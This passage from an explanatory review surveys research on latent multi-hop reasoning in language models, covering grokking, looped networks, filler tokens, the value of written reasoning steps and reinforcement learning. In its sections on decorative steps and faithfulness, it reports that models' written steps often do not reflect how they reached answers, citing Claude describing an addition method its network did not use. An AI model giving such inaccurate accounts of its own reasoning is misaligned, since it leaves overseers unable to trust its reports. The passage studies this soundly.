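Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They applied the lens at every layer and every filler token, and subtracted the average over many questions to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question. They gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which picked out the likely values. It identified the right ones 82 to 94 per cent of the time across four kinds of task in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Without the second model, the right values were among the top two tokens in 35 to 85 per cent of cases. All four tasks had clear intermediate values, so the method might do much worse on reasoning that doesn't divide into clear steps.

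To see whether the model used these values, the researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and tungsten's atomic number plus 93. They moved the stored activations for 100 dots from one question into the other. The answer to the question that supplied the dots rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, but the model gave that answer only 13 per cent of the time. For systems of equations, the figure was 6.4 per cent, and most of the answers that changed were wrong for both questions.

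In these two tests, the dots might have carried the finished total as well as the fact. A further test on sums of two facts makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because moving only the dots where one of the facts was readable had most of the effect, and moving the others had almost none. The rate of complete changes may have been low partly because the original question was still in the input, where the model could use it when answering.

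## When does training produce a general rule for joining facts?

Experiments on a finished model can show how it joins two facts, but not why it learned to, because outsiders don't know everything in its training data. Researchers therefore also train small networks from scratch on made-up facts. A program creates a few thousand entities with names like e17, connects them at random through relations with names like r5, and writes out each connection as an atomic fact. It then works out which two-hop questions these facts can answer and puts only some of those questions in the training data. The experimenters know every fact and combination in the training data, and the network has little basis for guessing answers because the connections are random.

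### Generalization long after memorization

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a world of 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation, with 20 facts about each entity, or 40,000 in all. They trained the network on every fact individually. The 95 per cent that were linked facts also appeared in two-hop questions with answers, while the other 5 per cent, the isolated facts, never did. In one run, the training data had 7.2 two-hop questions for every linked fact, or about 274,000, which is roughly 38 per cent of those that the linked facts could answer.

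An eight-layer network trained on this data got over 99 per cent of the training questions right after about 14,000 steps, each an adjustment of its parameters. But it got no more than 9 per cent of new questions about linked facts right, because it had mostly memorized the answers. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and its accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100 per cent. This took around 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data, enough to go through all the examples more than a thousand times. When a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, researchers call it grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in networks learning small algorithmic tasks.

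After 2 million training steps, the network still could not answer questions that joined two of the isolated facts, although it recalled each one perfectly.

Wang and colleagues explain both results by what the network has to store. If it memorizes, it must store 274,000 answers in addition to the 40,000 facts. If it follows a rule, it needs one copy of the facts in its lower layers for the first hop and another in its upper layers for the second, for a total of at most 80,000 entries. Training included weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero, which in the long run favours the solution that needs less storage. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner, as the explanation predicts, and so did more questions per fact. With 18 questions per linked fact, the network got 97 per cent of new questions right before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities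 without changing this ratio made no difference.

But the second copy contains only the facts that training used as a second hop. Training didn't require the network to store isolated facts in its upper layers, so the network couldn't retrieve them from there.

A different task supports this explanation. When the network had to identify the older of two entities, it could look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. It learned to compare entities even when their ages were isolated facts. In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out some ages and gave only comparisons with other entities. The network worked out most of the missing ages and answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large model of the time, scored at most 37 per cent with the relevant facts in its prompt, while guessing would have scored 33 per cent.

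It's less clear that grokking marks the moment when a network acquires a rule. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), on familiar kinds of question, networks that hadn't grokked followed the same internal path as networks that had. A network could also grok without forming the general two-step circuit, or form the circuit without grokking. So a late jump in test accuracy isn't enough to show that a network has begun to use a rule.

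### Only the second fact needs practice

Wang and colleagues paired isolated facts only with each other, so they couldn't tell whether the first fact or the second caused the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an eight-layer network on a world of the same size, with the same 7.2 questions per linked fact, and tested all four pairings of linked and isolated facts.

The network learned to answer new questions only when the second fact was linked. It reached 100 per cent on new questions that joined two linked facts and, later in training, passed 80 per cent on those that joined an isolated first fact to a linked second one. When the second fact was isolated, it scored almost zero whether or not the first was linked, even after 3.5 million training steps.

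If this pattern holds, a network can answer "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" only if its training included Lennon's marriage as the second step of another question, such as one about the spouse of the founder of the Quarrymen (Lennon's first band). The training doesn't need to have included "the performer of Imagine" in any two-hop question.

A new first fact can work because the network comes to represent Lennon in much the same way whichever fact leads to him. To test this, the researchers took the activations for a bridge entity from one fact and put them into a question that reached the same entity through a different fact. Early in training, this usually changed the network's answer. Later, the answer stayed the same when the replacement came from a linked fact, and later still when it came from an isolated one. Each change happened as accuracy rose on the matching group of questions.

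The second fact is harder to retrieve because the network learns to look up single facts in its lower layers. Given "Lennon's spouse", the lower layers find Ono, and the upper layers only turn that result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Lennon, so the upper layers have to look up his spouse, which training on single facts doesn't train them to do.

Two tests are consistent with this account. For single facts, a simple linear formula could predict the network's final activations from those at layer 5 almost perfectly. It did much worse for two-hop questions, which still required computation in the upper layers. The researchers also blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. Accuracy barely fell when this cut off the entity in a single fact, but it fell to nearly zero when it cut off the bridge in a two-hop question.

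This might also explain why Balesni and colleagues couldn't get Llama to join facts by training the second fact of each pair into its upper layers. A layer can learn to produce a fact when the bridge entity's name appears in the text without learning to retrieve it when the lower layers have inferred that entity.

If the diagnosis is right, training the upper layers to do the lookup should fix the problem. The researchers fed layers 6 to 8 the network's internal activations for an entity and a relation, and trained those layers to give the right answer for each isolated fact. This substantially improved accuracy on the two-hop questions the network had been getting wrong, although its training included no two-hop questions that used the isolated facts.

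### Using the same layers twice

A looped network gets a similar result without the extra training stage. In the version these researchers tried, the upper half of the layers shared the lower half's parameters, so the network in effect ran one set of layers twice. Since those layers must look up one fact on the first pass, they can look up another on the second. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing parameters this way let a network join isolated facts, though it learned to do so slowly.

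The table shows accuracy on new two-hop questions. The last column is for real facts from Wikidata, written as sentences.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network | Looped, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | Linked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Linked | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Linked | Isolated | almost 0 | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0 | 84% | 66% |

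Scores on two isolated facts depend on the network's design. In the invented world, a looped network modelled on Llama got 54 per cent, and one with only four layers got about 10 per cent. The real facts weren't typical of ordinary text. To get enough combinations per fact, the researchers chose 100 exceptionally well-connected people and used the facts about them and their neighbours.

Looping did far worse on a stricter test. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built two worlds of 500 entities each, which shared relations but no entities. The network learned the single facts of both worlds but saw two-hop questions about only one of them. It then got 71 per cent of new questions right in that world and 8 per cent in the other. In the worlds described so far, an entity with an isolated fact usually had plenty of linked facts too, but here no entity in the second world had any.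 The training data also had only two questions per linked fact, instead of 7.2, which may have lowered both scores.

The looped network found the bridge on its first pass, after which the logit lens gave the right entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds. But the activations only loosely resembled the entity's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it when its name appears in the input, so the second pass received the bridge in an unfamiliar form. Fu and colleagues mixed the activations with the embedding in roughly equal parts, without retraining, and accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent in both worlds. They then built this mixing into a new kind of looped network, which learned to join facts almost perfectly in fewer steps.

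So a standard network fails on isolated facts because of how it stores and passes on information, not because of a limit shared by all neural networks.

### One hundred thousand invented people

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* used training text closer to prose than symbols like e17, consisting largely of sentences about 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend, an enemy and six other attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. The researchers divided the people into two groups of 50,000 and kept each person's friend and enemy in that person's group. They wrote short biographies of everyone. For one group, the exposed people, they also wrote sentences that joined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". After pre-training, they fine-tuned the networks on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested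 them on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group.

Without the joined sentences, a network based on GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) correctly answered 97 per cent of the single-fact questions in both groups and about 1 per cent of the two-hop questions. The best mixture raised its two-hop score to 76 per cent for the people the joined sentences were about, but none of the nine versions of the training text helped with the others.

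The 76 per cent is weaker evidence of a rule than it looks, because only the questions were new. The network had already been trained on joined sentences about these people. If one of those sentences gave the birthplace of Marcus's friend, the network could have stored it as one more fact about Marcus and used that to answer the question.

Other results in the study suggest recall. Training only on sentences that named the friend, and so spelled out both steps ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"), left accuracy at 2 per cent. No network could answer three-hop questions about anyone. The best network scored 76 per cent on two-hop questions overall, but only 60 per cent on those whose single facts it got right. If it had been joining those facts, it should have scored higher on these questions. The paper's single-fact scores are not all consistent, so the two figures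 may not be strictly comparable. The researchers suggest that the networks learned associations with particular people and not a reusable way of combining facts.

### Longer chains

Even when every fact is linked, longer chains require far more training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style networks on a world of 500 entities and 20 relations. They increased the number of training questions until the network answered more than 80 per cent of new questions correctly.

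| Length of chain | Possible orders of relations | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 400 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Three hops | 8,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four hops | 160,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop took about ten times as many questions, though Yao and colleagues didn't try fewer than 20,000 for two hops, so the true minimum there may be lower. The network improved abruptly. With 1 million four-hop questions it got 6 per cent right, and with 2 million it got 100 per cent. In a world half the size, it needed 4,000 questions for two hops, 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four. Three chain lengths are limited evidence of exponential growth, but Yao and colleagues also found a reason for it. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four-hop chains from just 20,000 questions. It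 still had to join four facts, so most of the questions it had needed before were due to the number of ways to combine the relations.

The falling percentages in the last column are a sign of generalization. At four hops, the network trained on an eighth of the possible questions and correctly answered every question in a sample of the rest.

Longer chains also need more layers. These networks found the bridge entities one after another, from the lower layers upwards, and Yao and colleagues argue mathematically that the number of layers this requires grows in proportion to the number of hops. Training on short chains before longer ones greatly reduced the data needed, while mixing all lengths from the start helped only a little. With either method, the data needed still grew with the number of hops.

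### Facts that share a context

Ordinary training text contains few exercises in joining facts, but it often puts related facts close together. Developers bring more facts together when they pack several documents into one training sequence to save computation. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested whether packing helps a model combine what the documents contain. They further trained Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles that came with sets of multi-hop questions. Some models trained on one article at a time, and others trained on several articles listed for the same question, packed together.

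Packing several articles into each training sequence improved accuracy on one set of questions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 62 per cent of them correctly after training on one article at a time and 79 per cent after training on six at a time. But larger packs could make recall less accurate. With ten articles per sequence, the Gemma model got the content wrong in 47 per cent of the articles whose titles it recalled correctly, compared with 16 per cent after training on one at a time.

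The benefit of packing articles together largely disappeared when the researchers stopped attention from passing between them. It also depended on changing which articles were grouped together. Gemma scored 59 per cent with no packing, 64 per cent with new pairs of articles on every pass through the data, and 57 per cent when the pairs and their order never changed. A model that always sees two articles together may be worse at recalling one without the other.

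The models wrote out the relevant articles from memory before they answered, so this wasn't latent reasoning in the strict sense, despite the paper's title. Packing helped them choose the right articles and, when the packs were small, recall the contents. The experiment is good evidence that a shared context helps models recall related facts, but it can't show whether a shared context helps them join facts in a single forward pass.

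### Is exposure necessary?

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition* concludes that a model can join facts about people only if those people appeared in joined facts during pre-training. If the claim covers every kind of network, the looped networks are a counterexample, because they joined facts they had only seen separately. The claim has more support for standard networks, since Wang and colleagues also found that these networks failed to join pairs of isolated facts, regardless of the ratio of questions to facts and even when they were larger.

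The experiment with invented people adds less evidence than its size suggests. Its networks had at most 774 million parameters, and its text was synthetic. Only two relations, friend and enemy, could lead to another person, so each person had eight single facts and 16 two-hop facts. At that ratio of two, the networks had much less to gain from a rule than at a ratio of 7.2. If they answered largely from recall even for the exposed people, they had no rule to apply to anyone else. The researchers argue that more parameters can't make up for a missing training signal, which is plausible, but they tested this only on small models.

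Because the groups were closed, an unexposed person's friend was also always unexposed, so both facts were isolated. The four-way test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggests that the friend's exposure is what matters. The model might have been able to join the facts for an unexposed person with an exposed friend, but the experiment included no such people.

This would partly explain why large models succeed on real facts. Writers often refer to people and places by description, as in "the president's wife was born in Ohio", which joins two facts without naming the bridge, in this case the wife. A well-known fact has probably been the second step in many such sentences. In Balesni and colleagues' successful experiment, the invented fact came first (Nadia's favourite language is Scala) and the familiar one second (Martin Odersky created Scala). Greenblatt's radon question follows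 the same order. It starts with Tesla's age at death, which writers rarely use to work out anything else, and then identifies an element by its atomic number, as many texts do.

Joined facts may be too rare in ordinary text for this explanation to work. Based on Wang and colleagues' results, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* puts the ratio needed for grokking at around 5.4. It cites a ratio of about 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a standard set of multi-hop questions. Famous facts might have a much higher ratio than average, but outsiders can't check this for commercial models.

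Training on joined facts also seems unlikely to explain the longest chains. With 1,000 relations instead of 20, a four-hop chain could follow a trillion different sequences of relations, and no training text could cover a useful share of them. If GPT-6 Astra really follows four or five hops, it probably reuses one lookup procedure several times, as a looped network does, or takes shortcuts for some of the hops.

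Researchers could test the explanation on large models by reversing the Scala experiment. They would teach a model one invented fact about Odersky, such as his favourite soup, and then ask for the favourite soup of the creator of Scala, so that the familiar fact comes first and the isolated one second. A standard model should fail even if it can answer the question about Nadia, and a looped model should be more likely to succeed.

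## What do written reasoning steps add?

A model that can't join two facts in one forward pass can usually join them if it writes down the first result. GPT-4o, for example, failed on most of the SOCRATES questions until it could write out its steps. The steps add no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why they help so much. They may let the network do a longer computation, or they may let it use links between facts that its training text covered well. Both explanations assume that the content of the steps matters, which several experiments have tested.

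### More computation from the same layers

In a network with 40 layers, a result that forms in layer 35 is available only to the layers above it, even when the network processes later tokens. If the model writes the result down, the result enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and all 40 layers can work on it. Ten written tokens therefore allow up to 400 layers of sequential computation.

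Suppose someone lines up five cups, swaps pairs of them many times, and asks for the final order. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so a model with a fixed number of layers probably can't work out the final order after a long enough series without writing anything down. If it writes down the order after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, the researcher Haotian Ye describes a proof that written steps let transformers solve a wider class of problems. He cautions that the proof concerns what a network could compute, and that training may never produce a network that can do it.

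### What one layer cannot do

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on how well a network with a single attention layer can join facts without written steps. The prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's job ("Helen is a doctor"), then asks for the job of John's mother.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's job, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send the name of John's mother, Helen. Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's job, so she must send the whole list of jobs to be sure of including it. For n people and n possible jobs, the list takes n log₂ n bits.

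Attention in one layer works under the same restriction, because it collects information from all the sentences at once. It can carry at most H(d + 1)p bits from Faye's part of the prompt, where H is the number of attention heads (units that collect information in parallel), d is how many numbers each head produces, and p is the number of bits per number. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong if

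H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is 12,480 bits, enough for the jobs of about 1,200 people. With 2,400 people, the theorem implies an average error rate of at least 18 per cent over all possible lists and questions.

The proof applies only to a single layer, because a second layer could look up Helen's job after the first had found her name. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper networks have a similar weakness, but the 32-layer Llama model in Balesni and colleagues' experiment could join two facts from its prompt without writing out any steps. The theorem also covers only facts in the prompt, so it can't explain why models fail to join facts they learned in training.

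Writing "Helen" should remove the difficulty for a single layer too. But Peng and colleagues prove that, for long enough chains of lookups, the number of written steps the layer needs grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

Their results for deeper networks depend on a widely accepted conjecture about computer memory, and they apply only to problems above some unknown size. According to Quanta Magazine, Peng and other colleagues posted a proof in December 2024 that deeper transformers cannot solve certain composition problems. This proof does not rely on such a conjecture. Larger networks can solve larger problems, but for any given network some problems will be too large.

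### Facts that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, looked in the training text for the reason written steps help. A page about France gives its capital, and a page about Paris describes the climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of its capital. A model has therefore learned both facts well but may have seen little text that connects France directly with the climate of Paris. If it first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it can then use what it learned about Paris.

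The same idea works for probabilities. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose that weather reports mention heavy rain and flooded roads, while bus notices mention flooded roads and late buses. No text mentions both rain and buses. From the reports, a model learns that the road floods on 80 per cent of rainy nights. From the notices, it learns that the bus is late 90 per cent of the time when the road is flooded and 20 per cent of the time when it is clear. The chance of a late bus after rain is then

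0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

If it rains on one night in ten and the road floods only after rain, the bus is late on about 26 per cent of all mornings. A model that has never seen rain and buses together may give roughly that overall figure if it answers directly.

A model that writes out steps estimates the chance of a late bus by repeated trials. In 80 per cent of runs it writes that the road is flooded and then puts the chance at 90 per cent. In the rest it writes that the road is clear and puts the chance at 20 per cent. No single run gives the right answer, 76 per cent, but the average approaches it over many runs.

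Prystawski and colleagues tested this with networks trained from scratch on artificial worlds. Each world had 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another at random. Each training example showed only a small neighbourhood of linked variables, and 25 pairs of related but unlinked variables never appeared in the same example. The researchers then gave a network the value of one variable in such a pair and asked for the probability of the other.

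The network's estimates were much more accurate when it first generated values for intermediate variables and the results were averaged over ten runs. With only one or two runs, these estimates were less accurate than its direct answers. The network did about as well when it chose the intermediate variables itself as when the researchers chose the best ones. Generating values for irrelevant variables didn't help.

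The benefit of written steps depended on the training data. When the examples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the network didn't learn links reliable enough to chain. When each example showed nearly all the variables, steps made little difference. For pairs that had appeared together in small neighbourhoods, the network's direct answers were already almost perfect. With neighbourhood training and steps, the network needed about 200 million tokens to reach an accuracy that took about 650 million with direct answers, even though the training examples for the direct answers included the tested pairs.

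The researchers chose worlds with strong links between distant variables, which favours reasoning in steps. Still, their results fit those from SOCRATES, where models without written steps did worst on facts that rarely appear together in texts.

### Mazes and irrelevant searches

The steps had to be relevant in Prystawski and colleagues' experiment, but *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where they didn't. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained networks with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze. In the training text, each path came after a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that keeps exploring from whichever square looks most promising. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step the networks wrote.

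One group of networks trained on mazes with correct searches and paths. A second group trained on the same mazes and paths, but with each search taken from a different maze. A third group trained on paths alone. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each group found a working path.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No search | Correct search | Search from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
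| Without loops | Same type | 10 | 80 | 83 |
| Without loops | Another type without loops | 0 | 54 | 53 |
| Without loops | Caves with loops | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| With loops | Same type | – | 56 | 89 |
| With loops | Caves with loops | – | 62 | 95 |

Networks trained on irrelevant searches did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better. Yet none of the searches that the first group wrote was valid for the maze it was given. Mixing the two kinds of search in one training set lowered accuracy, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the text before the answer needs to be consistent but doesn't have to be correct.

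Even networks trained only on correct searches sometimes wrote an invalid search followed by a working path. Reinforcement learning made this more common in the network trained on mazes with loops. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56 to 89 per cent, while the share of its working paths that followed a valid search fell from 81 to 43 per cent. In the network trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed at around 98 per cent. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper by the same group, points out that this kind of training usually rewards only the answer, regardless of what the steps contain.

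These results are compatible with Prystawski and colleagues' findings. The prompt describes the whole maze, so a network can find the path without learning any facts from the search. It might use the extra tokens as working space, or, as Kambhampati suspects, they might make a good answer easier to retrieve. A network that relies on its search being correct may also copy mistakes from the search into the path. In Prystawski and colleagues' artificial worlds, the network needed the value of the intermediate variable, which irrelevant text couldn't supply.

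### Dots in place of words

A row of dots adds tokens but no reasoning, so it separates the effect of extra tokens from the effect of their content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used a problem called 3SUM. Given a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, the network must decide whether there are three entries whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. Here 10, 73 and 27 meet this condition, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

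On lists of 12 entries with three digits each, a small four-layer network scored 66 per cent when it had to answer immediately, which is close to guessing. With dots before the answer it scored 100 per cent, although the network without dots had trained for five times as many steps. The dots help because the network can use each one to add a different pair of entries. In the next layer it can check each sum against the rest of the list, and at the final token it only has to check whether any sum matched.

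The network had difficulty learning to use the dots. It succeeded when half the training examples had dots and the other half had written steps that added each pair separately. When trained with dots alone, it did no better than without them. It also generally failed when the written steps depended on one another, as steps in human reasoning usually do. Pfau and colleagues therefore expected ordinary text to teach the skill only if it contained enough reasoning that splits into independent parts. Brauer and colleagues later found that filler raised the scores of large models without special training for the task, which suggests that some models do learn it.

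But dots wouldn't help much with the cups, because they add no layers and the network can't work out the tenth swap until it has the result of the ninth.

### Steps that barely affect the answer

Most chains of thought are neither dots nor A* searches, so the artificial tasks leave open how much the steps matter in ordinary use. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, estimated this for mathematics problems, and have since revised the paper to include newer models. They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a model's reasoning, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and measured how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average of the two movements:

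score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The second test is meant to detect steps that look unnecessary only because earlier steps already give the result. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 95 to 94 per cent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30 to 10 per cent when they aren't. The step has little effect in the first case but a large one in the second, and its score is the average change, 0.105. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, an average change of at most half a percentage point.

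By this measure, nearly 60 per cent of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on the MATH problem set were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work. In some cases, the reasoning contained a mistake followed by a correct check, but the model still gave the wrong answer. The researchers could correct up to about half of these failures by adjusting the model's activations so that it attended more to the check.

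They also removed steps and had the model answer from what was left. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. A smaller Nemotron model trained on shortened reasoning then used an average of 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, and still got 88 per cent right. (The paper calls this a 66 per cent reduction, but it is a reduction of about a third.)

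The percentages depend on the cut-off and on the problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that harder problems should produce more steps that matter, because a model that can already answer an easy question has little need for its steps. Many of the MATH problems may be that easy for recent models. But on AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model's steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate, and it can't rule out that a decorative step led the model to a later step that did matter.

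### Helpful, faithful and sound

Written steps can help a model reach the right answer without being a faithful report of how it got there. They can also faithfully report a bad argument that the model did follow. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, accepts that the steps improve results but says they aren't necessarily faithful and that much of the text can be removed.

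The maze results add to the strong evidence that steps help. Networks trained on any search did far better than one trained on paths alone.

How faithfully written steps reflect a model's computation varies with the task. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 described a correct method, but not the ones its network had used. But when DeepSeek V3 solved equations in writing, each value became readable in its activations just before it appeared in the text. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful steps.

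Whether the steps are sound is what another Arizona State team, led by Chengshuai Zhao, questioned in 2025. As The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes, the team trained a model from scratch on simple operations on letters. One moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so that A becomes N. Another moves the last letter of a word to the front, so that APPLE becomes EAPPL. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

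- Task: the model had learned one operation and had to perform another.
- Length: it had learned on four-letter words and had to handle three or five letters, or a different number of steps.
- Format: the prompt had meaningless tokens inserted before the letters.

Performance dropped sharply each time. When the length changed, the model added or removed characters to fit the pattern it had learned. The team concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that works near the training data and fails beyond it. They also cited a response from Google's Gemini, a large commercial model, to the question of whether the United States was founded in a leap year. Its written reasoning correctly identified 1776 as a leap year, but its final answer was that 1776 was a normal year. When The Decoder tried the question, GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly.

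The failures on new tasks are weak evidence against reasoning, because a model trained on only one operation has had no chance to learn the other. The failures on new lengths and formats are stronger evidence, since a general rule for moving letters would work on five letters as well as on four. But a model trained only on four-letter words can do well in training without learning the general rule. A frontier model is trained on words of every length and far more varied reasoning, so the same changes might not affect it. Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that negative results, especially from smaller models, may not apply to the latest systems.

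Prystawski and colleagues' evidence in favour of steps also came from small networks, so the same reservation applies to it. But Valmeekam and colleagues also repeated their comparison on Qwen3 8B, a pre-trained model, and got largely similar results. Outsiders can't check how the full steps relate to the answers in the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought.

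## Does reinforcement learning create new combinations of skills?

Models learn much of their skill at written reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. This training raises their scores in mathematics and programming a lot, but researchers disagree about why. Some think it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Others think it can teach a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before.

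The method itself gives the sceptics a reason for their view. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

It then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can help.

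### What a thousand attempts reveal

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training by letting both try each problem many times. Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

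A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly fail if it tries once, but it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the originals caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, a 32-billion-parameter original was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. This suggests that the training did not teach new abilities, because if it had, the trained models should have kept their lead however many attempts the originals got.

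A model can solve more problems before reinforcement learning than after it if it is allowed many attempts. For example, it might initially solve each of two problems in 1 per cent of attempts. Training might then raise its success rate to 90 per cent on one problem but lower it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a first attempt would rise from 1 to 45 per cent. But given 1,000 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

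Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the original models were to generate the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the originals could already produce them. Distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Some of the original models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 in less than 5 per cent of its attempts, and it wrote at least one sound solution for 24 of them. It did the same for five out of six problems from a harder competition, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but luck doesn't seem to explain the result.

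A more basic problem with the measure is that a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would solve everything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use only as many attempts as a researcher could realistically run. But if a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is one in a million, 1,000 attempts will almost always all fail, and the ability will look absent. Training that raised the chance to one half would then seem to have created the ability, although it had only raised a probability that was already above zero. An average over a whole benchmark can also hide a gain on the hardest problems.

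### Functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that familiar benchmarks are poor tests for new skills, because pre-training may already have taught models to solve them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B the functions one at a time. The model read a function's definition and worked out what that function would do to a given string. The researchers kept the correct solutions, removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to remember what each function did.

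The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on pairs of functions, with the definitions still hidden. For example, if the first function removes repeated neighbouring letters and the second reverses the string, "tiheass" becomes "tiheas" and then "saehit". The model received a reward only if the final string was right. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on pairs from one group and tested it on combinations from the other.

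For comparison, they trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on single functions only. They trained another copy on the pairs by imitation, repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of new combinations each copy got right.

| Training after the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
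| Imitation on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

When reinforcement learning included pairs of functions, the model's accuracy on combinations of four rose from 1 to 15 per cent, although it had never practised on more than two at once.

Yuan and colleagues also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the model trained on pairs of functions and the model before reinforcement learning shrank as attempts increased, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, the gap grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the sceptics' result comes at least partly from testing models on problems they could already solve.

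The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues used. A player might have to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model first learned the basic skills of Countdown by imitation, then practised only the string functions during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on three-number puzzles was 17 per cent before reinforcement learning, 20 per cent after practice on single string functions, and 35 per cent after practice that included pairs. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

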